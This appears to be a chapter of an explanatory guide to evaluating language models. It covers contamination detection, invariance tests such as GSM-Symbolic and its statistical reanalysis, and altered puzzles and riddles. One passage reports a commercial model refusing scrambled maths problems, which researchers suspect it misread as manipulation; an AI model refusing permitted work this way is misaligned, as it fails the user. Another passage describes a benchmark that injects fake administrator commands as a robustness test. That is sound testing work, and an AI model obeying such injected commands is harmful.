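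The Self-Critique detector averaged an AUC of 0.70 on one model and 0.64 on another, while five older detectors averaged between 0.42 and 0.59. An AUC of 0.70 means that, when comparing a problem the model saw in training with one it didn't, the detector rates the unseen problem as more likely to have been seen three times in ten. That is too often to support a claim about any single problem. A problem with only one natural solution could also be wrongly flagged as seen.

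*LaRA* (Gwak, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) examined the model's internal activations instead. It blanked out key information in a question and measured how much the activations changed, compared with the change for similar questions. Together with two related measures, this distinguished seen from unseen problems with an AUC of 0.80 on one model. But the test used only 30 seen and 30 unseen problems per model. All the unseen problems came from a single contest in 2026, so the detector may have responded partly to the source of the problems.

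### Completing a test item from memory

An evaluator can also give the model part of a test item and ask for the rest. OpenAI did this with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs and feature requests from open-source Python projects. Each task in the benchmark gives the model a description of the problem and the code before the fix, and the model must write a change that passes hidden tests.

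OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 for two reasons. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) first describes faulty tests. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that the model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name. In 26, the tests checked for features that the problem description didn't mention. The other seven had various faults.

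The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI reviewed, which it had chosen because o3 struggled with them. The 82 faulty problems are 16.4% of the whole benchmark. If no model could solve them without memorising the answers, a model that hadn't memorised any could score at most 83.6%. The best reported score was already 80.9%.

The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem for up to 15 turns, varying its approach. All three reproduced parts of some problems or their original fixes. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of a problem's description and the exact code change when given only the problem's ID. This is stronger evidence of contamination than GPT-5.2 reproducing a fix, because GPT-5.2 had been given a hint that described the required behaviour.

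Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but contamination can also help a model pass a faulty test. One problem's tests required a parameter called *edit_only* that the description did not clearly specify. GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning trace that a later version of the software had introduced this parameter. A model that remembered the fix could therefore pass a problem that a capable programmer who had never seen it could fail.

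Completion tests can miss contamination, because a model may have learned from a text it can't recite. They can also produce false alarms if the questioner gives away the answer. GPT-5, the questioner, was given the original fixes, so OpenAI used another model to check the strongest cases for such leaks. Even a genuine recitation shows only that the model saw the item, not how much this raised its score. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. It found fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model reproduced a complete fix.

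### Comparing old items with new ones

If a model has memorised an old test, it should do worse on a new one of equal difficulty. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Scale AI, 2024) tested this with GSM1k, a new set of human-written word problems designed to match GSM8K. Accuracy was up to 8 percentage points lower on GSM1k, and several model families did worse at almost every size, but the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. This suggests that memorised questions contributed little to the leading models' scores. Training on grade-school word problems would help equally on both sets, so the comparison cannot detect it.

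The comparison also depends on the two sets being equally hard, which is difficult to ensure with contests. Shojaee and colleagues at Apple compared results on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong high-school students. People did better in 2025, which suggests the questions were easier, but the models did worse. The researchers took this as a possible sign that the 2024 questions had been in the training data.

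That is plausible, since the 2024 questions had been online for longer. Tao and colleagues also think some models may have seen the 2024 questions in training, and probably did not see the 2025 ones. But each edition has only 30 questions. For a model that solves about 70% of such questions, the difference between its scores on two editions has a standard error of about 12 percentage points. Asking the same questions many times does not reduce this error. Similar drops in several models are not independent evidence either, since all the models faced the same questions.

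The human results are an unreliable guide to how hard the questions are for models. Different students took part each year, and the 2025 group may have been stronger. Even if the 2025 questions were easier for people, they may have been harder for models, since Kordi and colleagues found only weak links between human and model difficulty. Developers may also have used AIME 2024 scores to choose between versions of a model, which would favour versions that happened to do well on those questions, even without training on them. An evaluator could test the contamination explanation on models whose training ended before both contests. If those models also did worse on the 2025 questions, contamination could not explain their lower scores.

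### Editing the numbers

As with the pencil problem, an evaluator can change a number and see whether the model still gives the original answer. In January 2026, Liu, Zhao and colleagues ran this test on three reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters (*Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*). They used grade-school problems in 11 languages and kept only those that a model could solve within ten attempts without writing any reasoning. They then changed one number in each problem.

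The largest model returned the original answer for 32% of the English problems without a reasoning trace and 20% with one. These figures overstate memorisation, because about 10% of the edits left the right answer unchanged. If the model got all of those right, it returned the outdated answer for about 24% of the problems whose answer did change without a trace, and about 11% with one. The model also had ten attempts at each problem, which gave the old answer more chances to appear.

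A model can also give the outdated answer because it misread the new number, and a model that gives the correct new answer may still have seen the problem and learned its method. Liu and colleagues also reworded the problems without changing the answer. The largest model then solved 81% of the English ones without a trace and 99% with one. The failures without a trace don't necessarily mean that the model depended on the original wording, because a model with a 10% chance of success per attempt fails all ten attempts 35% of the time, even on an unchanged problem. GSM-Symbolic uses similar edits to test robustness, varying the names and numbers in GSM8K questions, while altered versions of famous puzzles test whether a model still gives the familiar answer.

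### Generating more instances than a model could store

*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) generates problems for 44 tasks, from adding lists of numbers to Sudoku. The paper reports that each task has more than 10¹⁵ possible problems. If the training data held 10¹² random problems from a task, the chance that it included a particular new one would be below one in a thousand. Solver programs check that each problem has a solution and find every correct answer. On the hardest tasks, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 56% and Llama 3.3 70B scored 27%.

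A task can have many instances that differ little from one another. The paper counts more than 10¹⁸ instances of Tower of Hanoi, with 3 to 12 disks, varied starting positions and letters as names for the pegs. If each peg gets a different letter, there are only about 12 billion combinations of starting position and names, and renaming the pegs does not change the puzzle. Another task is to place *n* queens on an *n* × *n* chessboard so that none attacks another, for boards of size 4 to 12. Without extra constraints, there are only nine such puzzles, and their solutions are easy to find online.

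Most of the tasks vary more than this, so exact recall is unlikely to explain much of the scores. Practice on similar problems may explain a great deal, as Srivastava and colleagues accept. They regard learning a general strategy from such problems as genuine learning and want the benchmark to measure it. Low scores on BeyondBench don't show that the same models memorised their answers on other benchmarks, because BeyondBench's problems may be harder.

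### Private tests and unpublished questions

Keeping a test private should prevent contamination, but it may not keep the test useful for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied saturation in 60 benchmarks and found no meaningful difference between public and private ones. They measured saturation as

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE.

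Here *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models, and SE is the estimated standard error of the difference. *S* is near 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to tell apart. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, with *S* of at least 0.7. Older benchmarks and those with fewer questions tended to be more saturated.

The finding about private tests is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of the four were saturated, for example, the true saturation rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. The study also compared benchmarks at one point in time, so it did not directly measure how fast they became saturated.

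The measure depends on a debatable choice. Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if a benchmark had only the square root of its number of questions, so that very large benchmarks would not dominate the results. If the top model scores 92% and the fifth 90% on 10,000 questions, their formula gives *S* = 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With the usual standard error, *S* is almost zero, because a two-point gap on that many questions is very unlikely to be chance. Switching to the usual standard error left only 18% of the benchmarks in the same saturation category, although the overall ranking of benchmarks changed little.

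Saturation is also different from contamination. A private test can become saturated because models get better at the task, without memorisation inflating its scores. The study therefore gives no reason to doubt that secrecy protects against memorisation. Secrecy can still fail, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to the developer's servers. Developers can also train on public problems of the same type as those in the private test.

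Questions from unpublished research protect better against memorisation. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians launched First Proof with ten questions that had come up in their own work. They had already found the answers but kept them encrypted for about a week while others tried to solve the problems with AI. A model could not have memorised a published solution to these exact questions, although a closely related result might have been published. Once the organisers release the answers, later models could memorise them, so each new round needs new questions.

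## Does the answer survive changes that should not matter?

Most correct answers stay correct when only the names in a problem change. Changing the numbers, spelling or layout lowers accuracy more, especially in smaller models. The size of the drop is less certain, because the best-known study used only 100 original questions and its changes also made the arithmetic harder.

In an invariance test, the evaluator changes the names, numbers, wording, order or layout of problems without changing the method needed to solve them, then compares the model's accuracy on the original and changed versions. A model that follows a general procedure should do about equally well on both.

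### From a problem to a template

To make many variants of one problem, an evaluator replaces its details with variables. Mia's pencil problem becomes this template:

> [Name] buys *a* packs of *b* [items] and gives away *c* of them. How many does [name] have left?

The answer is always *a* × *b* − *c*, and the evaluator adds the condition that *c* is smaller than *a* × *b*. A program then fills in the blanks. Mia's own numbers are 3, 12 and 5, which give 31. Two variants are:

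> Omar buys 4 packs of 15 crayons and gives away 8 of them. How many does Omar have left?

> Lena buys 7 packs of 24 stickers and gives away 39 of them. How many does Lena have left?

The answers are 52 and 129. Both variants need one multiplication and one subtraction, like the original. But 7 × 24 is harder to compute than 3 × 12, so a model could choose the right method for Lena's problem and still get the wrong answer.

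### GSM-Symbolic

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 100 questions from GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. They generated 50 variants of each question, checked ten of each 50 by hand, and tested 25 models on all 5,000. By their count, 21 of the 25 models did better on the originals than on a typical set of variants. Gemma2-9b-it, a small open model from Google, fell from 87% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 94.9%. Changing only the names lowered scores less than changing only the numbers.

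The researchers thought the losses might be a sign of contamination. They also hypothesised that the models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot do genuine logical reasoning.

They found it notable that scores varied between sets of 100 variants. Gemma2-9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart, but chance alone could produce a wider spread. If a model has an 80% chance of solving each question, its scores on sets of 100 have a standard deviation of 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 sets will typically be about 18 points apart. Gemma2-9B's standard deviation was only 3 points, probably because it solved some questions in nearly every version and failed others in nearly every version.

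Some of the published figures may also be wrong. The results list 25.6% on the variants for both Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, although the two scored 50% and 33% on the originals. Gemma-7b's loss of 24.4 points is therefore the largest of any model. When Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Gemma-7b lost 0.3 points. They suggest that changes in the models or small differences in prompts explain such gaps, but a copying error in the original table would also explain this one.

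### How much can 100 questions show?

A model's score on 100 questions is an estimate of how it would do on all questions of that kind. If the questions are independent, the standard error of the estimate is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*),

where *p* is the accuracy and *n* the number of questions. At 90% accuracy and 100 questions, this is 3 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 84% to 96%. Reducing the standard error to 1 point would take 900 questions.

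Comparing each variant with its own original makes the test more sensitive. Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 originals and 85 of 100 variants, one per original. If the two sets were unrelated, the 5-point difference would have a standard error of 4.7 points. Now suppose the model solves 84 questions in both versions, six only in the original and one only in the variant. The difference is still 5 points, but its standard error falls to 2.6 points because most questions have the same result in both versions. Even so, if originals and variants were equally hard, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur about one time in eight.

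Using 50 variants of each question helps less than it seems to, because the variants are not independent. A model that misunderstands "twice as many" in one version will probably misunderstand it in the others. If answers to variants of the same question have a correlation of 0.5, 5,000 answers carry about as much information about the model's general accuracy as 196 independent ones:

5,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.5) ≈ 196.

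At 80% accuracy, the standard error is then 2.9 points, compared with 0.6 points for 5,000 independent questions. Adding variants also doesn't make the score on the originals more precise, because each question still has only one original.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average score on the 50 variant sets differed significantly from the original score, which they treated as exact. For Gemma2-9B, that average has a standard error of 0.4 points, so a one-point difference would have looked significant. Desi Ivanova and two colleagues objected in 2025 that the original score is also an estimate, and that most of the differences are no longer significant once the test accounts for its uncertainty.

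In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not significant under those assumptions, but they reject the assumptions. They argue that a model should solve every renamed version of a question if it truly understands the question, and none if it doesn't, so treating each answer as a weighted coin toss misses what they want to measure. They show that Gemma2-9b sometimes fails on a renamed question after solving the original.

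This reply supports the claim that models are inconsistent, but not the claim that variants lower accuracy. A model can fail some variants of questions it solved, solve some variants of questions it failed, and still score the same on both sets. Only a lower score on the variants would hint that the model had memorised the originals.

### The 2026 reanalysis

Długosz and colleagues retested 20 of the open models with a method that allows for differences between questions. For each model, they fitted the equation

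log-odds of a correct answer = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × *Variant* + *u*_question,

where *Variant* is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The term *u*_question is a random effect, which gives each question its own level of difficulty, shared by the original and its 50 variants. The number of interest is *b*₁, which shows how much the change from original to variant alters the odds of success on the same question. For Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, the odds fell to 0.23 of their original value. On a question that Phi-2 would solve half the time in its original form, that means a 19% chance on a variant.

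To test whether chance could explain a result, they drew 100 questions at random from the original 100, allowing repeats, and refitted the equation. They did this 2,000 times per model. They kept each question together with all its variants, so 50 variants of one question never counted as 50 separate questions.

Eight of the 20 models showed a significant loss at the usual 5% level. These are some of the results, with the chance of a difference at least this large if originals and variants were equally hard (the *p*-value):

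| Model | Originals | Variants | Change in points | *p*-value | *p*-value corrected for 20 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | −20.3 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | −7.6 | 0.013 | 0.250 |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | −7.9 | 0.024 | 0.432 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 77.0% | 69.9% | −7.1 | 0.078 | 0.864 |
| Gemma-2-27b-it | 90.0% | 87.6% | −2.4 | 0.378 | 1.000 |
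| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 33.0% | 35.5% | +2.5 | 0.511 | 1.000 |

Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so twenty independent tests would produce at least one 64% of the time even if no model had a real loss. The Holm–Bonferroni correction keeps this risk at 5%. It requires the smallest *p*-value to be below 0.05/20, the next smallest below 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first failure. Only Phi-2's *p*-value met its threshold.

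A model whose loss was not significant may still have lost accuracy. Accuracy fell in 19 of the 20 models, by an average of about 5 points across all 20, and 100 originals are too few to detect a loss of this size reliably in a single model. The count of eight also depends on the method, since an earlier version of the analysis, which fitted the equation only once per model, found ten. However, the 19 losses are not independent evidence, because every model answered the same questions. If the variants are slightly harder than the originals, nearly all models will do worse on them.

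### Larger numbers and different prompts

The variants were probably harder, because they contained larger numbers. At the size where the two sets differ most, the share of numbers below that size is 12 percentage points lower in the variants than in the originals. Długosz and colleagues measured each question's load by adding the base-10 logarithms of its numbers. Mia's problem has a load of 2.3, Omar's 2.7 and Lena's 3.8.

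They then added this load to the equation for the eight models with significant losses. A higher load was associated with lower accuracy in four of them. With the load included, the difference between originals and variants was no longer significant in four of the eight. But in some of these four, the estimated difference hardly changed. For Gemma-2b, the odds of a correct answer on a variant rose only from 0.42 to 0.49 times the odds on the original, so number size explains little of its loss.

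Mirzadeh and colleagues anticipated the objection about arithmetic. They extracted the calculations from Gemma2-9b-it's written answers and found that 98.9% were right on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If errors are independent, this difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points on problems with four calculations. The model's accuracy actually fell by almost 8 points, so arithmetic slips can explain only part of the drop.

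Długosz and colleagues also varied the eight solved examples that come before each question in the prompt. One version reworded the solutions, and another arranged them under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution". The other two required a short Python program, which a computer then ran, so the model no longer did the arithmetic itself. Five of the eight models showed no significant loss with any of these four prompts.

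Phi-2's loss of accuracy remained with both prompts in ordinary language but not with either of the programming prompts. When it wrote programs in the simpler format, it solved 66.6% of the variants, compared with 39.7% originally. Phi-2 could apparently find the method for many of these problems but failed to calculate the answers.

The smaller gap is weaker evidence for Llama-3-8B, because its accuracy on the originals fell from 55% to 21% with the reworded examples, and many of its answers were blank. A model that fails most questions in both versions has little room to show a difference. The researchers also chose all eight models because their losses had been significant in the first test. Some of those losses were probably large partly by chance, so we would expect them to shrink in a second test, whatever the prompt.

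### An irrelevant clause

In the GSM-Symbolic study, accuracy fell most when Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. Długosz and colleagues did not examine this part of the study. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, when five of the kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

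Accuracy fell by up to 65 percentage points. Phi-3-mini lost the most, falling from about 84% on GSM8K to 18%. The strongest model, o1-preview, fell from 95% to 77%, and GPT-4o fell from 95% to 63%. Losses this large are not sampling error, even with 100 questions. Showing the model eight solved versions of the same question, all without the extra clause, generally did not help, although a few of the weaker models did much better.

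Unlike the clause about small kiwis, some of the added clauses may be more relevant than the researchers intended. One problem asks how much more ten loaves of bread cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The expected answer ignores the donation, but a reader could reasonably wonder why the question mentions it. Both o1 models subtracted the donated items.

### Alice and her brothers

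In *Alice in Wonderland*, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2024) used very few problems but tested each one many times, the opposite of the approach in GSM-Symbolic. In the main problem, Alice has some brothers and sisters, and the model must say how many sisters one of her brothers has. The answer is the number of Alice's sisters plus one, since Alice is also his sister.

The researchers made four versions of the problem that differ only in the numbers and their order. GPT-4's success rate was nearly 0% when Alice had four sisters and one brother, and nearly 100% when she had four brothers and one sister. With 60 attempts per version, the standard error is at most 6.5 percentage points, so chance cannot explain this difference. The success rates of GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus also varied widely between versions, while most other models failed nearly every version.

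The swings could have a mundane cause, such as trouble with small numbers or family terms. To check this, the researchers kept the first sentence and asked easier questions:

| Question | What it requires |
|---|---|
| How many brothers does Alice's sister have? | Knowing that sisters share their brothers |
| How many siblings does Alice have? | Adding the two numbers |
| How many girls are there? | Counting Alice along with her sisters |

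Models that had always failed the main problem solved most of the control questions, and the large swings in accuracy disappeared. The models could therefore read the sentence, add the numbers and recognise that Alice is a girl. Unlike the control questions, the main problem also requires them to look at the family from the brother's position. Difficulty with this step could explain why models fail, but not why the same model succeeds with some numbers and fails with others.

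Adding the sentence "Alice is female" raised average accuracy, although the problem already calls her "she". Large differences between the four versions remained.

By 2026 the original problem had been public for almost two years, and models might have been trained on it. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun et al., 2026) therefore tested reasoning models on less exposed problems, including one about male and female friends. DeepSeek-R1 solved 59% of attempts at the friends problem, compared with 80% on the AIME 2024 contest. Its results on the friends problem varied widely between versions. One smaller model trained on R1's reasoning traces scored 73% on AIME and 0.3% on the friends problem. A score that close to zero looks more like a single misreading repeated every time than like fragility. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini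 varied little between versions and averaged above 70% across three problems of this kind.

Repeated attempts can establish that a model fails on a particular problem, but not how common such problems are, for the same reason that 50 variants of one question do not count as 50 questions. Nezhurina and colleagues acknowledge that their variations lack diversity, and they point out that GSM-Symbolic found no real breakdown in strong models such as GPT-4o when only names and numbers changed. Small changes do little harm to strong models on average, but they can still cause very large swings in accuracy on a few simple problems.

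### Scrambled contest problems

In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harder mathematics. They altered the text of the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems in 13 reversible ways without changing the mathematics. Some changes are mild, such as inserting "not not" before adjectives and numbers. Others reverse the order of the words, alternate the letters of two different problems, or write the text back and forth across a grid. The prompt explains how to undo every change except "not not", which needs no decoding.

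The strongest models were largely resilient. Averaged over all 13 changes, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lost up to 54% on average and up to 100% on some changes. Claude 4.6 Opus lost 52%, mostly because it refused to answer. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified the scrambled text as an attempt to manipulate the model. Refusals fail the user but don't measure mathematical ability. Newer models have since replaced all three commercial models.

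We should expect many of the 13 changes to matter. Anyone solving a problem written as alternating letters must first recover the text. Separating the letters also breaks up the tokens, which often cover whole words. On the 2024 problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the text ran back and forth in rows and 65% when it ran up and down in columns. The mathematics was the same, so the difference must come from decoding.

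The token budget may also have added to the losses, because unscrambling uses some of the 32,000 tokens allowed and the researchers counted answers that reached the limit as wrong.

In a separate experiment that involved no decoding, Golikov and colleagues gave the models several ordinary, unrelated problems in one prompt and scored only the last. A problem's position in the list should not affect its answer, but all the open-weight models were less accurate when other problems came before the scored one. In the models whose attention the researchers measured, 10% to 16.5% of attention in the middle and late layers still went to the earlier problems and their solutions. This fits their explanation that earlier reasoning interferes, but they did not test whether removing that attention would restore accuracy.

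### Typos, spaces and quotation marks

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) changes eight benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, in ways that are more likely in ordinary use than scrambled grids. It adds typos and extra spaces, puts quotation marks or blank lines around the prompt, adds a persona or an emotional phrase, and paraphrases the question. In checks by people and by a language model, 99.8% of the changed questions still contained everything needed to answer them.

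The table shows how many percentage points four of the models lost on six multiple-choice benchmarks.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Characters around the prompt | Added personas or phrases | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal thinking) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

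Commercial models lost about as much from word-level changes as open ones did. However, each figure is the loss from the worst change in its group, averaged over the benchmarks. Picking the worst of several noisy scores exaggerates the typical loss. GPT-5 also ran with almost no reasoning, which probably made it less robust than at its normal settings.

Reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly more robust to three word-level changes. Its accuracy fell by an average of 2.8 points without a reasoning trace and 2.4 points with one, although the trace raised its accuracy overall.

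A single change altered the order of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This figure overstates the problem for anyone choosing between models, because it includes swaps between neighbouring models that are nearly equal. The old and new rankings had a correlation of about 0.9 or higher after some changes, such as splitting words, but only 0.63 to 0.73 after changes involving quotation marks or blank lines.

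Romanou and colleagues also separated two reasons for a model's errors. Suppose two models each give 50% correct answers on a set of questions, with four versions of every question. One model solves half of the questions in all four versions and fails the other half in all four. The other solves every question in two of its versions. The first has gaps in its knowledge, while the second is sensitive to phrasing. The researchers calculate brittleness as

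brittleness = (variance between versions of the same question) / (total variance).

The brittleness score is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. It was around one half for most of the open models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. Because the score is a share, a model that makes few mistakes can still have a high brittleness score. The researchers ran each version only once. Some answers might have changed on a second attempt with the same wording, so the researchers treat their figures as an upper limit on the effect of the changes.

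### Increasing the severity

The effect of changing a prompt can depend on both the kind of change and the amount. When Romanou and colleagues added more typos to each prompt, the accuracy of Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-32B declined fairly steadily. Extra spaces and blank lines had little effect in any quantity, while larger numbers of quotation marks caused sharper drops. Combining two kinds of change could reduce accuracy far more than either alone, with losses of up to about 45% for Qwen3-8B on MMLU.

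A severity ladder makes such comparisons systematic. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, expanded the 100 GSM-Symbolic questions into 4,473 tests, with seven kinds of change at five levels each. For most kinds, the level depends on how much of the text changed:

change = 1 − 2*M*/*T*,

where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the combined length of the two versions. Adding 120 characters of irrelevant text to a question of 120 characters gives a score of 0.33. Replacing a single digit gives less than 0.01, although it can change the answer. The score therefore measures visible change and not difficulty, and level 3 for typos need not be as hard as level 3 for paraphrases.

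Golsefid summarises each accuracy curve by its Collapse Point, the lowest level at which accuracy is below 80% of the model's score on unchanged questions. If a model scores 90% on those questions, the threshold is 72%. This is a much smaller drop than the fall to near zero that researchers reported on large puzzles.

The four models tested, among them OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached this point on different kinds of change. The stronger models coped well with paraphrases, typos and formatting changes. GPT-4o-mini had trouble with added context that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled easily. A test with only one kind of change at one level could have missed this difference or made it look like a difference in general robustness.

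All four models reached their Collapse Points when the prompt contained conflicting instructions, which ranged from a mild suggestion to a fake command from an administrator. It isn't obvious that a model should always ignore these, because developers train models to follow instructions. A model that obeys a command to use the wrong operation may still understand the original problem.

The exact position of a Collapse Point is also uncertain, because each level has about 128 tests on average for each kind of change. If a model's true accuracy at some level is 75%, it will score below a threshold of 72% about one time in five by chance. If evaluators report the whole accuracy curve with its standard errors, readers can judge whether a model really became less accurate at that level or fell just below the threshold by chance.

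## Does the answer change when a familiar problem is altered?

Language models often give the well-known answer to a famous puzzle even when a change to the puzzle makes that answer wrong. Most models tested in 2025 and 2026 did this frequently, but a few rarely did. People make some similar mistakes, which limits what these failures show about whether models reason.

Invariance tests change only details that should not affect the answer, so a model can pass them by ignoring the changes. An altered-puzzle test keeps the look of a familiar problem but changes something that affects the answer, so a model that recalls the old solution gets the new problem wrong.

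### The chameleon puzzle

For *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 97 puzzles that are common on the internet and edited each slightly to make it trivial. In one of the originals, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The task is to determine whether all the chameleons can end up the same colour.

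The chameleons cannot all become the same colour. Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the third by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. If all the chameleons were one colour, the other two counts would both be 0, and so would their difference. But the differences start at 2, 2 and 4, and changes of 3 cannot bring any of them to 0.

The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Each purple chameleon can now meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 are maroon. The correct answer is now yes, but a model that reproduces the original answer from memory will output no.

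OpenAI's o1 correctly answered yes, but an evaluator who checked only the final answer would miss a flaw in its reasoning. It reused the argument from the original puzzle and concluded that an all-maroon island was possible merely because that argument no longer ruled one out. Its reasoning left out the fact that the purple and yellow chameleons could simply pair off.

All ten models did worse on the trivial versions than on the originals. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 79.4% to 17.5% and o1 from 86.7% to 59.8%. The smallest drop was o3's, from 87.6% to 74.2%. Human annotators checked eight models' solutions for material from the original puzzles. They found some in 76 of GPT-4o's 97 solutions and 38 of o1's. In 22 cases, o1 gave a wrong answer and its solution was nearly the same as for the original.

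### Separating recall from inability

A model may also get a trivial version wrong because it cannot solve even the easy problem, or because the edited text is confusing. To check this, Malek and colleagues made a third version of 64 puzzles, with the logic of the trivial version but a new description. The chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, and when fans of two teams meet, both switch to the third. A model that cannot do the logic should fail with either description, but a model misled by the resemblance to the famous puzzle should do better with the new one.

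| Model | Original puzzle | Trivial version | Trivial version, new description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

All nine models in this comparison did better with the new description, so resemblance to the original puzzles probably caused some of the failures, though how many varies by model. GPT-4o regained 19 of the 25 points it had lost, but o1 regained only 9 of 27 and still got 41% of the trivial versions wrong. The football fans in the new description follow the same rules as the chameleons in the original, so o1 may still have recognised the puzzle. On these 64 puzzles, o3 did no worse on the trivial versions than on the originals, and its 5-point gain from the new description is about three puzzles.

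Malek and colleagues had o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash write the new descriptions, then checked and edited them. Text written by a model may be easier for models to follow, so the control may overstate how much resemblance matters.

### Riddles without the trick

In June 2026, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, ran a similar test on both models and people. They took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each so that it no longer contained a trick. Three of them work like this:

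| Riddle | Original version and its answer | Altered version | Correct answer now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of three doors is safest? | The lion behind the third door has not eaten in three years, so it is dead: the third door | The first door leads to an empty room, and the lion has not eaten in three days | The first door |
| What am I? | I live if you feed me and die if you give me water: fire | I thrive if you give me water | A plant |
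| Why is one of six eggs still in the basket? | Six people each took an egg, and the last took the basket with the egg in it | Five people each took an egg | Nobody took the sixth |

Nine models answered every riddle ten times. On average they solved 84.9% of the originals and 50.7% of the altered versions. The 100 human participants, who each answered six riddles, did better on the altered versions, solving 80.5% of them and 50.5% of the originals. In 90.8% of the models' errors on altered riddles, the model answered as if the riddle still had a trick.

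The researchers tested which riddles the models had memorised by giving them the first 40% of each original and asking for the rest. The more closely a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and to fail the altered version. But a model can memorise a riddle and still solve the altered version. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recited 43% of the riddles almost word for word. Claude's accuracy fell from 98% on the originals to 35% on the altered versions, while Gemini's fell only from 96% to 86%.

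None of the models had extended reasoning switched on, and the prompt asked for one answer with a one-sentence explanation. People had no time limit. The same models may therefore fail less often at their normal settings.

One could also argue that the models' mistake is reasonable, because questions that look like riddles almost always contain a trick, and a phrase such as "How is this possible?" suggests that something needs explaining. Fascendini and colleagues reply that the models still failed to check whether this particular question contained a trick. People who read the same misleading phrases mostly answered literally.

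### What a human comparison changes

Human participants solved four in five of the altered riddles, so most were clear enough to answer. Without their results, we could not tell whether the riddles themselves were bad questions.

Most participants probably had no memorised answer, so the comparison does not show that people are better at resisting one. They solved only half of the originals, and the researchers excluded eight responses from people who already knew the riddle. A fairer control would use people who know the originals by heart, though they can make mistakes too. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many people say two, although the ark was Noah's.

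In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) found that people and models make similar errors in everyday reasoning. They gave 142 people and 46 models short scenarios and asked which of two words better completed each one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. People were right 71% of the time, compared with 90% for DeepSeek-R1 and 87% for GPT-5.2.

In one scenario, coffee is on the table and Ali turns on the stove, and people had to say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. The expected answer is "colder", since the coffee is not on the stove, and 79% of people chose it. When the researchers replaced the coffee with stew, fewer than 1% chose "colder". Changing the object also affected models' answers. Carelessness does not fully explain the human errors, because a second group tended to repeat their mistakes when they saw the same questions again.

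Some of these answers may not be mistakes, though. Someone who turns on a stove when there is stew on the table is probably about to heat the stew, so "warmer" is a sensible guess about what happens next.

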